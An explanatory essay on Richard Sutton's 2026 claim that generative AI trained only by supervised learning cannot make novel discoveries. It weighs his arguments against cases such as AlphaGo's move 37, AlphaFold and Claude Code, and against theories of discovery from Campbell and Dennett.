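# Richard Sutton's claim that generative AI cannot make novel discoveries

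## What Sutton said and the terms needed to follow it

Richard Sutton is a professor of computer science at the University of Alberta and chief scientific advisor at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He and his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). At the end of May 2026 he posted a recorded talk on X arguing that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, cannot make novel discoveries if it has only learned to imitate examples. He reasoned that such a system cannot tell which of its own outputs are good.

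Many laboratories want AI to do research in science and mathematics. If Sutton is right, a model that imitates human writing will never be enough for that, however good or large it becomes.

### The talk and its two versions

Sutton made the recording, "AI Creativity and Discovery", for a workshop on science and AI that he could not attend. The host, the SAIR Foundation, had earlier co-organised IPAM's *AI for Science Kickoff 2026*, a meeting of AI scientists and mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Sutton also spoke. *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), an unsigned commentary from The Context, reports that by 11 June the post sharing the recording had about 676,000 views and had drawn over a hundred comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

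Sutton called his claim "new and possibly controversial". It concerned generative AI "trained by supervised learning", meaning AI that has learned to reproduce examples, and he offered to explain "the sense in which" such AI is incapable of genuinely novel discovery. The most widely repeated version, that generative AI cannot make novel discoveries, omits both qualifying phrases.

The headline claim covers every product that people call generative AI, whatever its makers have added to it, so a single good theorem from a chatbot would refute it. The qualified claim covers only a model that was trained only by supervised learning and runs with nothing to judge its output. The same theorem would not refute this claim if a person or a proof-checking program had picked the one sound proof out of a thousand attempts. The Decoder's news report of the talk, *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI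 can't do real science*, preserves the distinction with the word "pure", and "pure generative AI" is a convenient name for what Sutton attacks.

Sutton's claim was shortened partly because of how his talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, begins. He opens with an old joke about a referee who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He then applies the joke to "pretty much all of what we mean by generative AI", including large language models (the systems behind chatbots), image and video models, and even newer methods for learning "world models", which predict how an environment will change. He narrows the target to the "garden variety" of generative AI only some minutes later, so anyone who stopped listening before then would have come away with the headline claim. According to the Context, the opening asserts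 more than the argument supports, and the transcript confirms this.

Sutton concedes that generative AI is extremely useful and a transformative technology. A mimic is worth having, he says, if it is faster, cheaper, smaller or easier to customise than the thing it mimics. For much everyday work, people don't want novelty. A summary that goes beyond its document is faulty, and when a chatbot adds something new to the facts, people call it a hallucination. Fiction is an exception, because people do want something new from it. But he thinks no one can say how original an AI's bedtime story is, because the internet is too big for anyone to check how close the story is to its sources.

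He also concedes that people can supply the missing judgment. In his view, someone who asks an image generator for a batch of pictures and keeps the best one has taken part in a discovery. The model produced the variety and the person did the judging. On this account, the model and the judge make the discovery together, so whether "the AI" made it depends on whether that term includes the judge.

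### How a generative model learns, and where its variety comes from

Supervised learning means training a model to reproduce the outputs in a set of examples. In the textbook case, each example pairs an input with the right output, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its answers come close to the given ones. A language model learns in much the same way, but ordinary text supplies both the input, a passage up to some point, and the output, the next token (a word or piece of a word). Many researchers call this "self-supervised" learning because nobody has to write labels by hand. Sutton doesn't make this distinction, and it hardly matters for his argument, since in both cases the model learns to match outputs already in the data.

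At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. The formula contains no term for whether a sentence is true, useful or new. It rewards the model for matching the data, and if the data are good, output that closely resembles them will usually be good too.

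A generative model is one that learns from examples in this way and then produces new text, images or other data resembling them. A base model is a language model at the end of this first stage, when it has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. If given a question, a base model may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the probabilities for the next token. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same request can produce different text. (Many image generators instead start from a field of random noise and clean it up step by step.) A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much the runs differ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where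 T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate words have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the program draws them at those rates at a temperature of 1. At 2, the rates become roughly 59, 26 and 15 per cent. At 0.5, the program draws the most likely word about 96 per cent of the time.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words appear more often, but it doesn't help identify which of them are worth keeping. Sutton's argument builds on this feature of generative models. He says that randomness makes an output novel and the training data make it good, and concludes that no output is both. This conclusion is the most disputed step in the talk.

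### Reinforcement learning and the systems Sutton exempted

In reinforcement learning nobody shows the model what to do. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to do again whatever earned a high one. The contrast with supervised learning is easiest to see in the size and direction of a single adjustment. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the weights change in proportion to

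R × ∇ log p(attempt),

where R is the reward and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more probable. Supervised learning follows the same expression with R fixed at 1 and with an example from the data in place of the model's own attempt. So there are two differences. The learner produces the material it learns from, and something scores that material.

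An evaluator is anything that distinguishes good candidates from bad ones, such as a person, a game result, a set of software tests or another model. Sutton describes discovery as a combination of variation (producing many different candidates), evaluation, and selective retention (keeping the best and building on them). He finds the same pattern in natural selection, the scientific method and animal learning, and he credits earlier thinkers, including Donald Campbell and Daniel Dennett, with recognizing its importance. He presents the application to modern AI as the new part. He says that pure generative AI has variation, but that supervised training leaves it with no way to evaluate its output at runtime (while it is in use).

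He then lists AI systems that in his judgment have found things both novel and good:

- AlphaGo, the Go program whose "move 37" in a 2016 match astonished professional players, and AlphaZero, which developed an original style of chess
- GT Sophy, which drives simulated racing cars better than any person
- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs that a computer can check
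- Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent
- a reinforcement learning system that assigns cars to passengers for a ride-hailing business

The Context adds AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly mutating and testing them, but Sutton does not name it. Claude Code is the surprising entry because at its core is a large language model, the kind of system targeted by the talk's opening joke. Unlike a bare model, Claude Code has surrounding software that lets it run the programs it writes, read the error messages and try again.

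### What "augmented" covers

Shortly after the list, Sutton makes a qualification on which most of the dispute depends. He says some language models have been "augmented in ways that make them more than generative ...", meaning more than something based on supervised learning alone. In the spoken version, he then adds that "to the extent that they are, this limitation applies". Read literally, this would apply the limitation to the augmented models, which makes little sense. He probably means that the limitation holds to the extent that a model still relies on supervised learning alone.

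Sutton does not say which additions are enough. The Decoder suggests search, verifiers, tools, reinforcement learning and formal validators, which is a reasonable guess at his meaning but goes further than anything in the talk. The omission matters because hardly anyone uses a base model unmodified, and the language models people use in 2026 have typically been through several more rounds of training.

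The first of these is usually more supervised learning, this time on worked examples of helpful answers, which teaches a model that continues text to respond to requests. In Sutton's terms, the model is still imitating. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is an evaluator, though a soft one, because it rewards whatever people tend to like. The third kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems that a computer can mark automatically. It is rewarded for reaching a correct final answer, passing a software test or writing a proof that a checker accepts. This process has variation, evaluation and retention in just the sense Sutton asks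 for, with the gains stored in the model's weights.

All of that happens before anyone uses the model, whereas Sutton's complaint is about runtime. A language model might practise on a million automatically marked problems, then answer a new one in a single pass with nothing outside the model evaluating its answer. Sutton's wording about supervised learning excludes this model from pure generative AI, but his wording about runtime might include it, unless the model can judge its own work as it goes along. He doesn't settle the question in the talk, and people who argue over whether "LLMs" can discover things are often arguing about this middle case without saying so.

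### How the claim fits with Sutton's other views

Sutton had been making related complaints for years. His best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (March 2019), argues that methods which make the most of growing computing power end up beating methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge, with chess programs and computer vision among its examples. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), within about a week. Language models fit Sutton's lesson awkwardly, because they use enormous amounts of computing but also rely on enormous amounts of human knowledge. In a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, Sutton said it remained to be seen whether an opposing approach would replace language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

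Sutton prefers systems that learn from experience. In 2025 he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, published "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the paper as being about the move from learning solely from human data to learning through a system's own interactions. That September the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton, who has been associated since then with the phrase "dead end", which appears in the title Patel chose. According to Patel's summary in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton holds that language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new design that can.

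This objection, that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, is different from the one in the May talk, which was about the lack of a judge. AlphaGo's weights were also fixed during its match, but it could search through possible moves and estimate which ones led to a win, and Sutton counts its move 37 as a discovery. By his own example, then, a system can discover things without learning while in use. Continual learning is part of his larger programme for intelligent agents, which centres on a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". In this design, an agent sets itself sub-problems and learns to solve them, much as a baby does when playing with one toy after another. The Tech quotes him as admitting that he has no large-scale examples to show, because reliable continual learning does not exist yet.

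Within two months of the talk, Sutton was speaking more broadly again. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that today's models mainly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover it themselves, according to *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (金, 2026). The report applies this to all current AI models, with no exception for augmented ones, although it also says he cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that the other path, learning from experience, works. It is a journalist's paraphrase, so the exact wording deserves little weight. Still, it suggests that headline writers did not entirely invent the headline claim, and that Sutton himself moves between the two versions, using the broader one on more general occasions.

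Three days before the Shanghai speech, news broke that Sutton was leaving Keen, the AI firm of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab, a company that would build on these ideas. It aims to create an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview on 19 July, Sutton said that he was raising money for the company and that he was somewhat disappointed by the past eight years, because the field had turned to human data after AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown what learning from simulated experience could do (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He was more hopeful about the recent arrival of AI agents, which he thought had reopened that route. Sutton now has a financial interest in the view that imitation is not enough, though he held it long before he had the company.

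In August 2026 he and his co-founder Khurram Javed gave an interview to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, titled *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He said language models were roughly a quarter of intelligence, a much more favorable view than calling them a dead end. He also rejected the idea that his opinions are radical. He said nobody needed the phrase "continual learning" before the current boom, because learning that was not continual would have made no sense.

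## The argument step by step and the objections to it

Sutton's talk contains two arguments for the same conclusion. He passes from one to the other without marking the change, so it is easy to suppose that refuting either of them refutes him. The novel-or-good argument comes with his opening joke about the referee:

1. At each step, a generative model either follows its training data or chooses at random.
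2. Output that follows the data is good, because people or the real world supplied good data, but it is not novel.
3. Random output is novel, but nothing makes it good.
4. So no output is both novel and good.
5. A discovery has to be both, so a generative model makes no discoveries.

The missing-evaluator argument comes later, with his account of how discovery works:

1. Discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention.
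2. A generative model trained only by supervised learning produces variation, but at runtime it has nothing with which to evaluate what it has produced.
3. Without evaluation there is no way to select what to keep.
4. So such a model, running on its own, makes no discoveries.

Sutton's novel-or-good argument is hard to reconcile with his remark, quoted by The Decoder, that a novelty whose value goes unrecognized "flickers away and is lost". Something of value can only be lost this way if it appeared in the first place, so the model must have produced something both novel and good, which the argument rules out. By the end of the talk, Sutton seems to have replaced his opening claim with a more modest one, that a model may well produce good new things but cannot recognize them.

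Sutton's reason for thinking the model cannot tell concerns goals. According to 金's report of his Shanghai speech in July, he said that training asks a language model to behave like a person, and that without a reward signal the machine cannot judge whether its own behaviour was good or bad.

### Whether an output can be both novel and good

The novel-or-good argument depends on the assumption that an output either follows the data or is random. A generative model's output can be both, because the model samples at random from probabilities it learned from the data. For example, it may pick a word at random from three candidates that the training data made plausible.

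A simple example shows how random choice can make a model's designs new while its training data makes them good. Suppose a model learns from 50 working designs for a toy car. Each design uses one of ten bodies, one of ten axles and one of ten motors, and every part fits every other, so there are 1,000 possible designs. If the model has learned which parts exist and picks one of each kind at random, 95 per cent of its designs will be absent from its data, and all of them will work.

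But if some motors fit only some axles and the 50 examples don't show which, many of the new designs will fail. How much quality a model loses in exchange for novelty therefore depends on how the parts of a thing interact and how much of that the model has learned. Calling the model's output "random" doesn't establish how much quality it loses, and mathematicians have proved that in some formal settings output can be both novel and valid.

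A weaker version of Sutton's premise is more believable: the further an output is from anything in the training data, the less reason the data give to think it is good. Raising the sampling temperature shows this tendency, since the text gets stranger and eventually stops making sense. The tendency implies that outputs that are both new and good are uncommon, perhaps very uncommon, but not that they never occur. The missing-evaluator argument can start from this weaker conclusion.

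A defender of Sutton could fairly object that nobody would call the fifty-first model car a discovery. This objection shows that the word "novel" is ambiguous. It can mean a new combination of familiar parts or a new principle, such as a concept that changes which combinations anyone would think of trying. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, had the second sense in mind when he told Sequoia Capital that current systems entirely lack the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them, which he considers the source of paradigm shifts in science.

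The argument fails on either meaning of "novel". If a new combination is enough, the toy cars are a counterexample. If novelty requires a new principle, the premise that random output is novel is false, because random draws almost never produce one. The stricter meaning would also remove several entries from Sutton's own list of successes. A ride-hailing system that assigns cars to passengers better than before has found good new assignments, but hardly a new principle of transport.

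### Why the missing-evaluator argument survives

Suppose the novel-or-good argument is wrong and one in every 1,000 outputs of some model is both novel and good. If someone draws 5,000 outputs, the chance that none is both novel and good is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. The batch therefore has about a 99.3 per cent chance of containing at least one such output, and it contains five on average.

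A person who picks one candidate at random from the batch of 5,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a good one, the same as if only one candidate had been drawn. Drawing the other 4,999 makes it nearly certain that the batch contains a good candidate, but doesn't help the person find it.

Now add an evaluator that passes every good candidate but also lets through some of the bad ones by mistake.

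| Share of bad candidates that pass | Good candidates kept (average) | Bad candidates kept (average) | Share of the pool that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no evaluator) | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5 | about 50 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 5 | about 0.5 | about 91% |

An evaluator that is wrong about only one bad candidate in a hundred sounds strict, yet more than nine-tenths of what it passes is still rubbish, because there was so much rubbish to begin with. The general rule is short. If p is the share of candidates that are good, r the share of good ones that pass and f the share of bad ones that pass, then

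odds that a passed candidate is good = p/(1 − p) × r/f.

The number of draws does not appear in this formula, so drawing more candidates makes the pool bigger without raising the share of it that is good. But it can make up for an evaluator that is too harsh. If the evaluator rejects half of the good candidates, drawing 10,000 instead of 5,000 restores the 99.3 per cent chance that at least one good candidate gets through. No similar remedy exists for an evaluator that is too lenient, and the rarer good candidates are, the stricter the evaluator must be. If only one in a million is good, a pool that is 91 per cent good requires an evaluator that passes no more than one bad candidate in ten million, and few evaluators outside mathematics and computing are that reliable.

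Retention can matter even more than this. Suppose a discovery takes two steps, and a model gets each one right once in 1,000 tries. Getting both right in the same attempt takes a million attempts on average. If an evaluator can recognize a correct first step, the system can keep it and work only on the second, and the average falls to about 2,000. This reduction depends on the evaluator recognizing that half-finished work is promising, which is often the hardest thing to judge.

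This arithmetic requires only that good new outputs be rare and mixed in with bad ones, not that they be impossible, so Sutton's argument can hold even though the opening joke is wrong. The argument is vulnerable, however, because the formula contains p as well as f, and a model that produced mostly good candidates would need hardly any evaluator.

### Goldberg's objection: evaluation during training

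Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University who works on language processing, objected that evaluation during training already shapes what a model produces. The model has been evaluated extensively before anyone runs it, and its weights reflect that evaluation.

In terms of the numbers above, the objection is that training can raise p. When the model was good once in 1,000 tries, the evaluator that passes 1 per cent of bad candidates left a pool that was 9 per cent good. If the model is good once in ten tries, the same evaluator leaves a pool that is about 92 per cent good. Making the generator a hundred times better therefore improves the pool about as much as making the evaluator a hundred times stricter. If training could make nine outputs in ten good, a single unexamined output would be about as likely to be good as a candidate from the best pool in the table.

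Sutton cannot easily deny that training involves evaluation, because he has said that it does. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he described continual backprop, an algorithm that he and colleagues published in *Nature*. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in a network to reduce its error. The network starts with random weights, and Sutton said that training gradually uses up the variety they supply. Continual backprop keeps adding units with new random weights so that there is always something new to try, and he said that "the operation of backprop is the tester". If backpropagation tests randomly generated features in Sutton's algorithm, it also does so in ordinary supervised training.

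Sutton can reply that supervised training tests the wrong thing, because it checks whether the model's output matches examples that people already have. Training therefore keeps features that help predict existing proofs but doesn't reward features that would help only with proofs nobody has written yet. If he is right, the judging that Goldberg describes does happen, but it raises p for familiar problems and leaves it near zero for new ones.

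Evaluation during training might also carry over to new cases. A student who learns from worked examples what makes a proof valid can often apply that standard to a new proof. We would need experiments to find out whether a model trained on examples learns such a standard or only what the examples look like. Goldberg's objection leaves open whether pure generative AI can discover things, but it shows that Sutton needs another premise to get from "no evaluation at runtime" to "no discovery". He must also assume that evaluation during training never carries over far enough to make discovery possible.

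The objection is much stronger against models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though Sutton's wording about supervised learning exempts them.

### Move 37, the case that fits best

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals would normally choose the third or fourth. Commentators wondered at first whether it was a mistake, but it turned out to be an excellent move, and AlphaGo won the game.

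David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind had described the design in *Nature* that January. Its four parts correspond closely to the missing-evaluator argument.

The first was an imitation network. The team trained it by supervised learning on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it learned to predict the human move correctly 57 per cent of the time. Next came self-play. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it came to beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of games. The team then used positions from self-play to train a value network, which looks at a position and estimates who will win. During a match, finally, a tree search used these networks to look ahead. It repeatedly followed the line of play with the highest total of

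estimated value + a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N),

where P is the probability that the imitation network gives to a move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search evaluated the position at the end of each line, passed the result back up the tree, and at the end AlphaGo played the move that the search had tried most often.

Silver later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. A program that only sampled from an imitation network with those odds would play the move about once in 10,000 such positions, and would have no basis for favoring it when it did. In AlphaGo's search, a move with a tiny P starts with a tiny bonus, but the bonuses of the popular moves shrink as the search tries them, so it eventually tries the unpopular move too. If the positions that follow look like wins, the move's estimated value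 rises and the search returns to it repeatedly. The search thus generated a rare candidate, evaluated it and kept it, and the evaluation made the difference.

Imitation played a larger part in AlphaGo's success than popular accounts suggest, since they tend to give self-play all the credit. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), an article on the founding of Oak Lab, says that AlphaGo began by learning from human games but credits its victory over Lee to moves no human had seen, which it discovered through self-play. In the version that Silver's team published, the self-play network was the stronger player, but the search took its candidate moves from the imitation network because it worked better that way. The team guessed that this was because human players consider a more varied set of promising moves. Supervised learning thus supplied the variation, which is the role Sutton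 leaves for it.

Move 37 also shows that an evaluator can be a learned part of the same system, and that it can be an estimate that is sometimes wrong. The Context gives a common explanation of why AlphaGo qualifies, which is that it had "a hard evaluation independent of the model itself", meaning the win or loss at the end of a game. That was true of training, but when AlphaGo chose move 37, the game was far from over and nobody outside the program had judged the move. AlphaGo evaluated it internally, using its value network and quick simulated games. If that is enough for Go, a language model that had learned to estimate the quality of its own ideas could not be disqualified merely because its evaluator was internal.

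Go is also an unusually favourable case because AlphaGo's programmers knew the rules and could give it a perfect simulator for looking ahead. Sutton makes this point himself in the interview with Sequoia Capital. He says games and formal mathematics work because people already know what each move does. He sees no real instances of a system that learns how its world behaves and then plans with what it has learned, though he allows that there is probably some odd counterexample. Move 37 is good evidence that adding an evaluator can enable an imitative system to make discoveries, but it is weaker evidence about fields such as biology, where no one can quickly simulate the consequences of an idea thousands of times.

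### AlphaFold, the hardest case

AlphaFold is also on Sutton's list, but it fits poorly there. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, with no opponent, game or reward. DeepMind trained the second version, AlphaFold2, on structures that laboratories had already determined by X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy, according to *Fold or flop*, a study of the quality of its predictions. This is textbook supervised learning, with the sequence as the input and the known shape as the right answer.

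*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* tested the system on structures that researchers deposited in the public Protein Data Bank after the cut-off date for its training data. The system remained accurate, including on new folds, meaning overall shapes unlike those it had seen before. AlphaFold's public database now contains more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the project's leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

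Sutton says that every system on his list has some additional feature that makes discovery possible. In AlphaFold, that feature is most likely the confidence score. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that a separate part of the network learns during training to predict how accurate each piece of a predicted structure is. The accuracy score is based on the distances between atoms that lie close together in the real protein. It is the average of the shares of those distances that the prediction preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At runtime there is no real structure to compare with, so AlphaFold uses this part of the network to estimate the accuracy score.

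The confidence estimate is reliable enough to use. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared it with the true accuracy of 10,215 protein chains held out of the training data and found it well calibrated, so a high score indicates a good prediction. Biologists also use it to choose between predictions. For *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, researchers had AlphaFold produce its default five models of a protein and kept the one with the highest average confidence. They followed the same three steps on a small scale, producing variants, scoring each one, and keeping the one that scored highest.

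AlphaFold does have an evaluator at runtime, so Sutton can include it on his list without contradicting his theory of discovery. But that evaluator was trained by supervised learning, on the same known structures as the rest of the network. The missing-evaluator argument assumes that supervised learning leaves a system with no way to evaluate its output. That is not true in general if an evaluator trained on examples can work on new cases.

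Sutton's claim can be partly defended against the example of AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2 is not a generative model in the usual sense, because it aims at one right answer per protein rather than sampling from a range of plausible ones. Sutton's claim concerns "generative AI trained by supervised learning", so he could say that it doesn't cover AlphaFold2. The training also involved more than copying laboratory results. The team had a trained network predict about 350,000 further structures, kept those with high confidence and trained the network again on a mixture of these and the real ones, which added a round of selection to the training. AlphaFold2's ability to judge its own predictions is also limited. *Fold or flop* notes that the confidence score reflects only local accuracy, so the parts of a predicted protein can each score well even when they are in the wrong places relative to each other.

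These replies defend only a narrower claim, that a model trained only to produce outputs, and never to judge them, has no way to judge them. That may well be true of a base language model. But then the remedy need not be trial and error or experience of the world, as Sutton's wider programme suggests. For some problems it could be more supervised learning, on examples of good and bad attempts. This approach suits protein structures because laboratories had spent decades producing tens of thousands of correct answers against which to score a prediction, whereas an open question in physics has no such stock of answers.

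### Claude Code and the difference between a model and a system

The most immediate complaint after the talk was that Sutton had contradicted himself by praising Claude Code, which runs on a large language model. The Context considers this objection valid against his loose phrasing but not against the core of his argument.

A defender of Sutton can reply that he was describing models without an evaluator. A model is a set of weights that turns an input into an output. A system also includes the program that sends the model requests, the tools it can use, the tests that accept or reject its work, and the memory that stores what passed. In Claude Code, for example, an error message is an evaluation that the weights alone could not have supplied. According to The Context, nearly all the counterexamples that commenters offered on Hacker News already included a person, a compiler or a search program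 acting as the evaluator.

*Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, by Eamon Duede and Daniel Friedman, describes a clear example of such a system. The program looked for better ways to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A language model wrote short pieces of code, each a rule for choosing a bin for the next item. A separate function ran every rule on test cases and scored it by the number of bins it used. A database stored the successful rules, and the program gave some of the best back to the model and prompted it to improve on them. After about a million rounds, the program had a rule that nobody had considered before. It packs the bins tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

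Duede and Friedman credit the whole system with discovering that rule, which seems right, because the discovery needed both the language model to write a million scraps of code and the scoring function to rank them. For the same reason, The Context argues that Sutton's three steps describe whole systems rather than their components. If so, his argument gives no reason to think that language models are the wrong approach to automated discovery, since they could supply the variation while other parts of the system do the rest.

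The reply does clear Sutton of contradiction, but generation and evaluation are less clearly separated in Claude Code than in the bin-packing program. A compiler can show that a program runs, but not whether it is useful or elegantly designed, or which of two working versions to keep. In an ordinary session, the language model makes many of those choices. It writes some of the tests, reads the results and decides what to try next. When a user leaves it to work alone, much of the evaluation comes from the same weights that produced the code. Like other current models, those in Claude Code have been trained with reinforcement learning, so Sutton need not count them as pure generative AI. Still, his example suggests that a language model can do some of the judging as well as the generating.

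Most of those who endorsed the talk supported a weaker claim than its headline. The Context calls Sutton "simply correct" about models that have only learned to predict text and have no outside judge, but half wrong about language models as a route to discovery. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called him "a genius and a legend" within hours of the original post, according to traeai's *Marc Andreessen on X*. But he immediately added that nobody had good definitions of "novel" or "discovery" before AI, and that people would use AI to create many new things without ever quite knowing what to call them. He was praising Sutton while doubting that his thesis has a definite meaning.

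### A finding about AI, or a consequence of the definitions?

A stronger version of Andreessen's doubt is that Sutton's claim may be true by definition. Sutton introduces the requirement of evaluation with the words "I would say", which suggests that he is proposing how to use the term "discovery". If discovery by definition includes evaluation, and pure generative AI by definition has a generator but no evaluator, then pure generative AI cannot discover anything, and no experiment could establish or overturn that conclusion. Even if such a model produced a brilliant theorem, the discovery would count as happening only when somebody recognized the theorem's value.

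The definition of discovery is too unsettled for Sutton to simply rely on his own. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) discusses a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that top scientists were getting useful new ideas from the company's o3 and o4-mini models. It predicts that experts will have difficulty agreeing on what would count as a scientific discovery by an AI.

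Duede and Friedman define discovery without requiring an evaluator. In their view, to discover something is to succeed in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge, whatever abilities the discoverer has. One of their main examples is the astronomer Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" on the chart from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say whether it conflicted with any theory. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and others later worked out that it came from a new kind of star, a pulsar, but almost everyone agrees that Bell Burnell discovered it.

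Sutton could answer that Bell Burnell did evaluate. She picked out one odd trace among many ordinary ones and thought it worth more of her time, which is selection even if she didn't know what she had selected. This seems a fair description of what she did, but it makes evaluation a much weaker requirement. Merely noticing that something looks different would then count, and quite a simple program can do that.

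Their contrasting case is more awkward for anyone defending bare generators. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck fragments of the Terracotta Army, the buried clay soldiers of the country's first emperor. Duede and Friedman deny that the farmers made a scientific discovery, because they found the fragments by accident, not by succeeding at answering or raising a question. A model that produces one good idea in 1,000 and cannot tell it from the others closely resembles those farmers. So when the success rate is low, the two definitions agree that the model has produced something, but whoever recognizes it makes the discovery.

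Duede and Friedman disagree with Sutton about models that are usually right. They imagine a future AlphaFold that works out the shape of a protein beyond the reach of human methods, after which an automated process designs a drug around it. They argue that it would be strained to say the shape was in use but undiscovered. Their argument relies heavily on what sounds natural to say, which is fairly weak support, and they concede that what counts as a gap depends partly on the interests of whoever is classifying the case. Even so, Sutton's definition has the odd consequence that a generator with no judge could answer nine in ten open questions correctly and still have discovered none of the answers.

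That case suggests an experiment that could count against the qualified claim, if its defenders mean it as an empirical one. Researchers would take a base model with only supervised training and choose in advance a set of problems whose answers nobody knew when the training data were collected. They would take one output per problem, with no retries, tools or hints from anyone who suspects the answer, and publish every result before anyone checked the answers. If a substantial share were right in ways that no source in the training data could explain, then generation without evaluation at runtime would have reliably produced new knowledge.

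A defender of Sutton's claim could still credit the discoveries to the people who checked the answers, but referees get no such credit for checking human proofs. The credit should depend on how much the checking contributed, which can be roughly estimated in bits of information. Choosing the one good candidate among 1,000 supplies about ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers. Confirming outputs of which nine in ten are good supplies about 0.15 of a bit per output, so in that case the generator did nearly all the work. Applying this estimate to a real announcement requires knowing how many attempts failed and what people told the model along the way.

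## Theories of how discovery works

Psychologists and philosophers have argued since 1960 about whether discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. The dispute matters because Sutton's argument depends on this being a fact about discovery, not just his own definition of the word.

### Campbell, Dennett and Cziko

Donald Campbell was an American psychologist known mainly for his social research methods. But his most important contribution, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Donald T. Campbell*, was an idea he introduced in a 1960 paper, "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". The idea is that a person with a problem produces one "thought trial" after another without knowing which will work, checks each against some standard, and keeps whatever passes. Campbell held that animals, scientists and whole species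 all make every real gain in knowledge this way.

His main reason is nearly a logical one. Anyone who learns something new has to go beyond what they already know, and there they have no knowledge to guide them. Gary Cziko's chapter *Universal Selection Theory*, in his book *Without Miracles* (1995), quotes Campbell's phrase for this, "fumbling in the dark".

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who has defended Campbell's theory since the 1980s, traces the idea to an 1855 book by the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, published four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Simonton (2022) writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Darwin bought Bain's book while writing his own but never read it. Simonton also quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them.

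The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar case in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (1975). The law of effect is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's rule that animals repeat behaviour that has worked and drop behaviour that hasn't. Dennett argued that anything that becomes better adapted must do so through an underlying process of generating and testing. Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* that Dennett later arranged creatures in a "tower" according to how they run the tests. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trying things and experiencing the consequences. Popperian creatures try things out in their heads first, which spares them the consequences of bad ideas. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have found.

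In Dennett's terms, AlphaGo was Popperian when it chose move 37, because it tested the move in its search before playing it. A base language model is harder to classify. It resembles a Gregorian creature in that its training text records the results of an enormous number of tests that people ran, but Gregorian creatures also use what they inherit to improve their own generating and testing.

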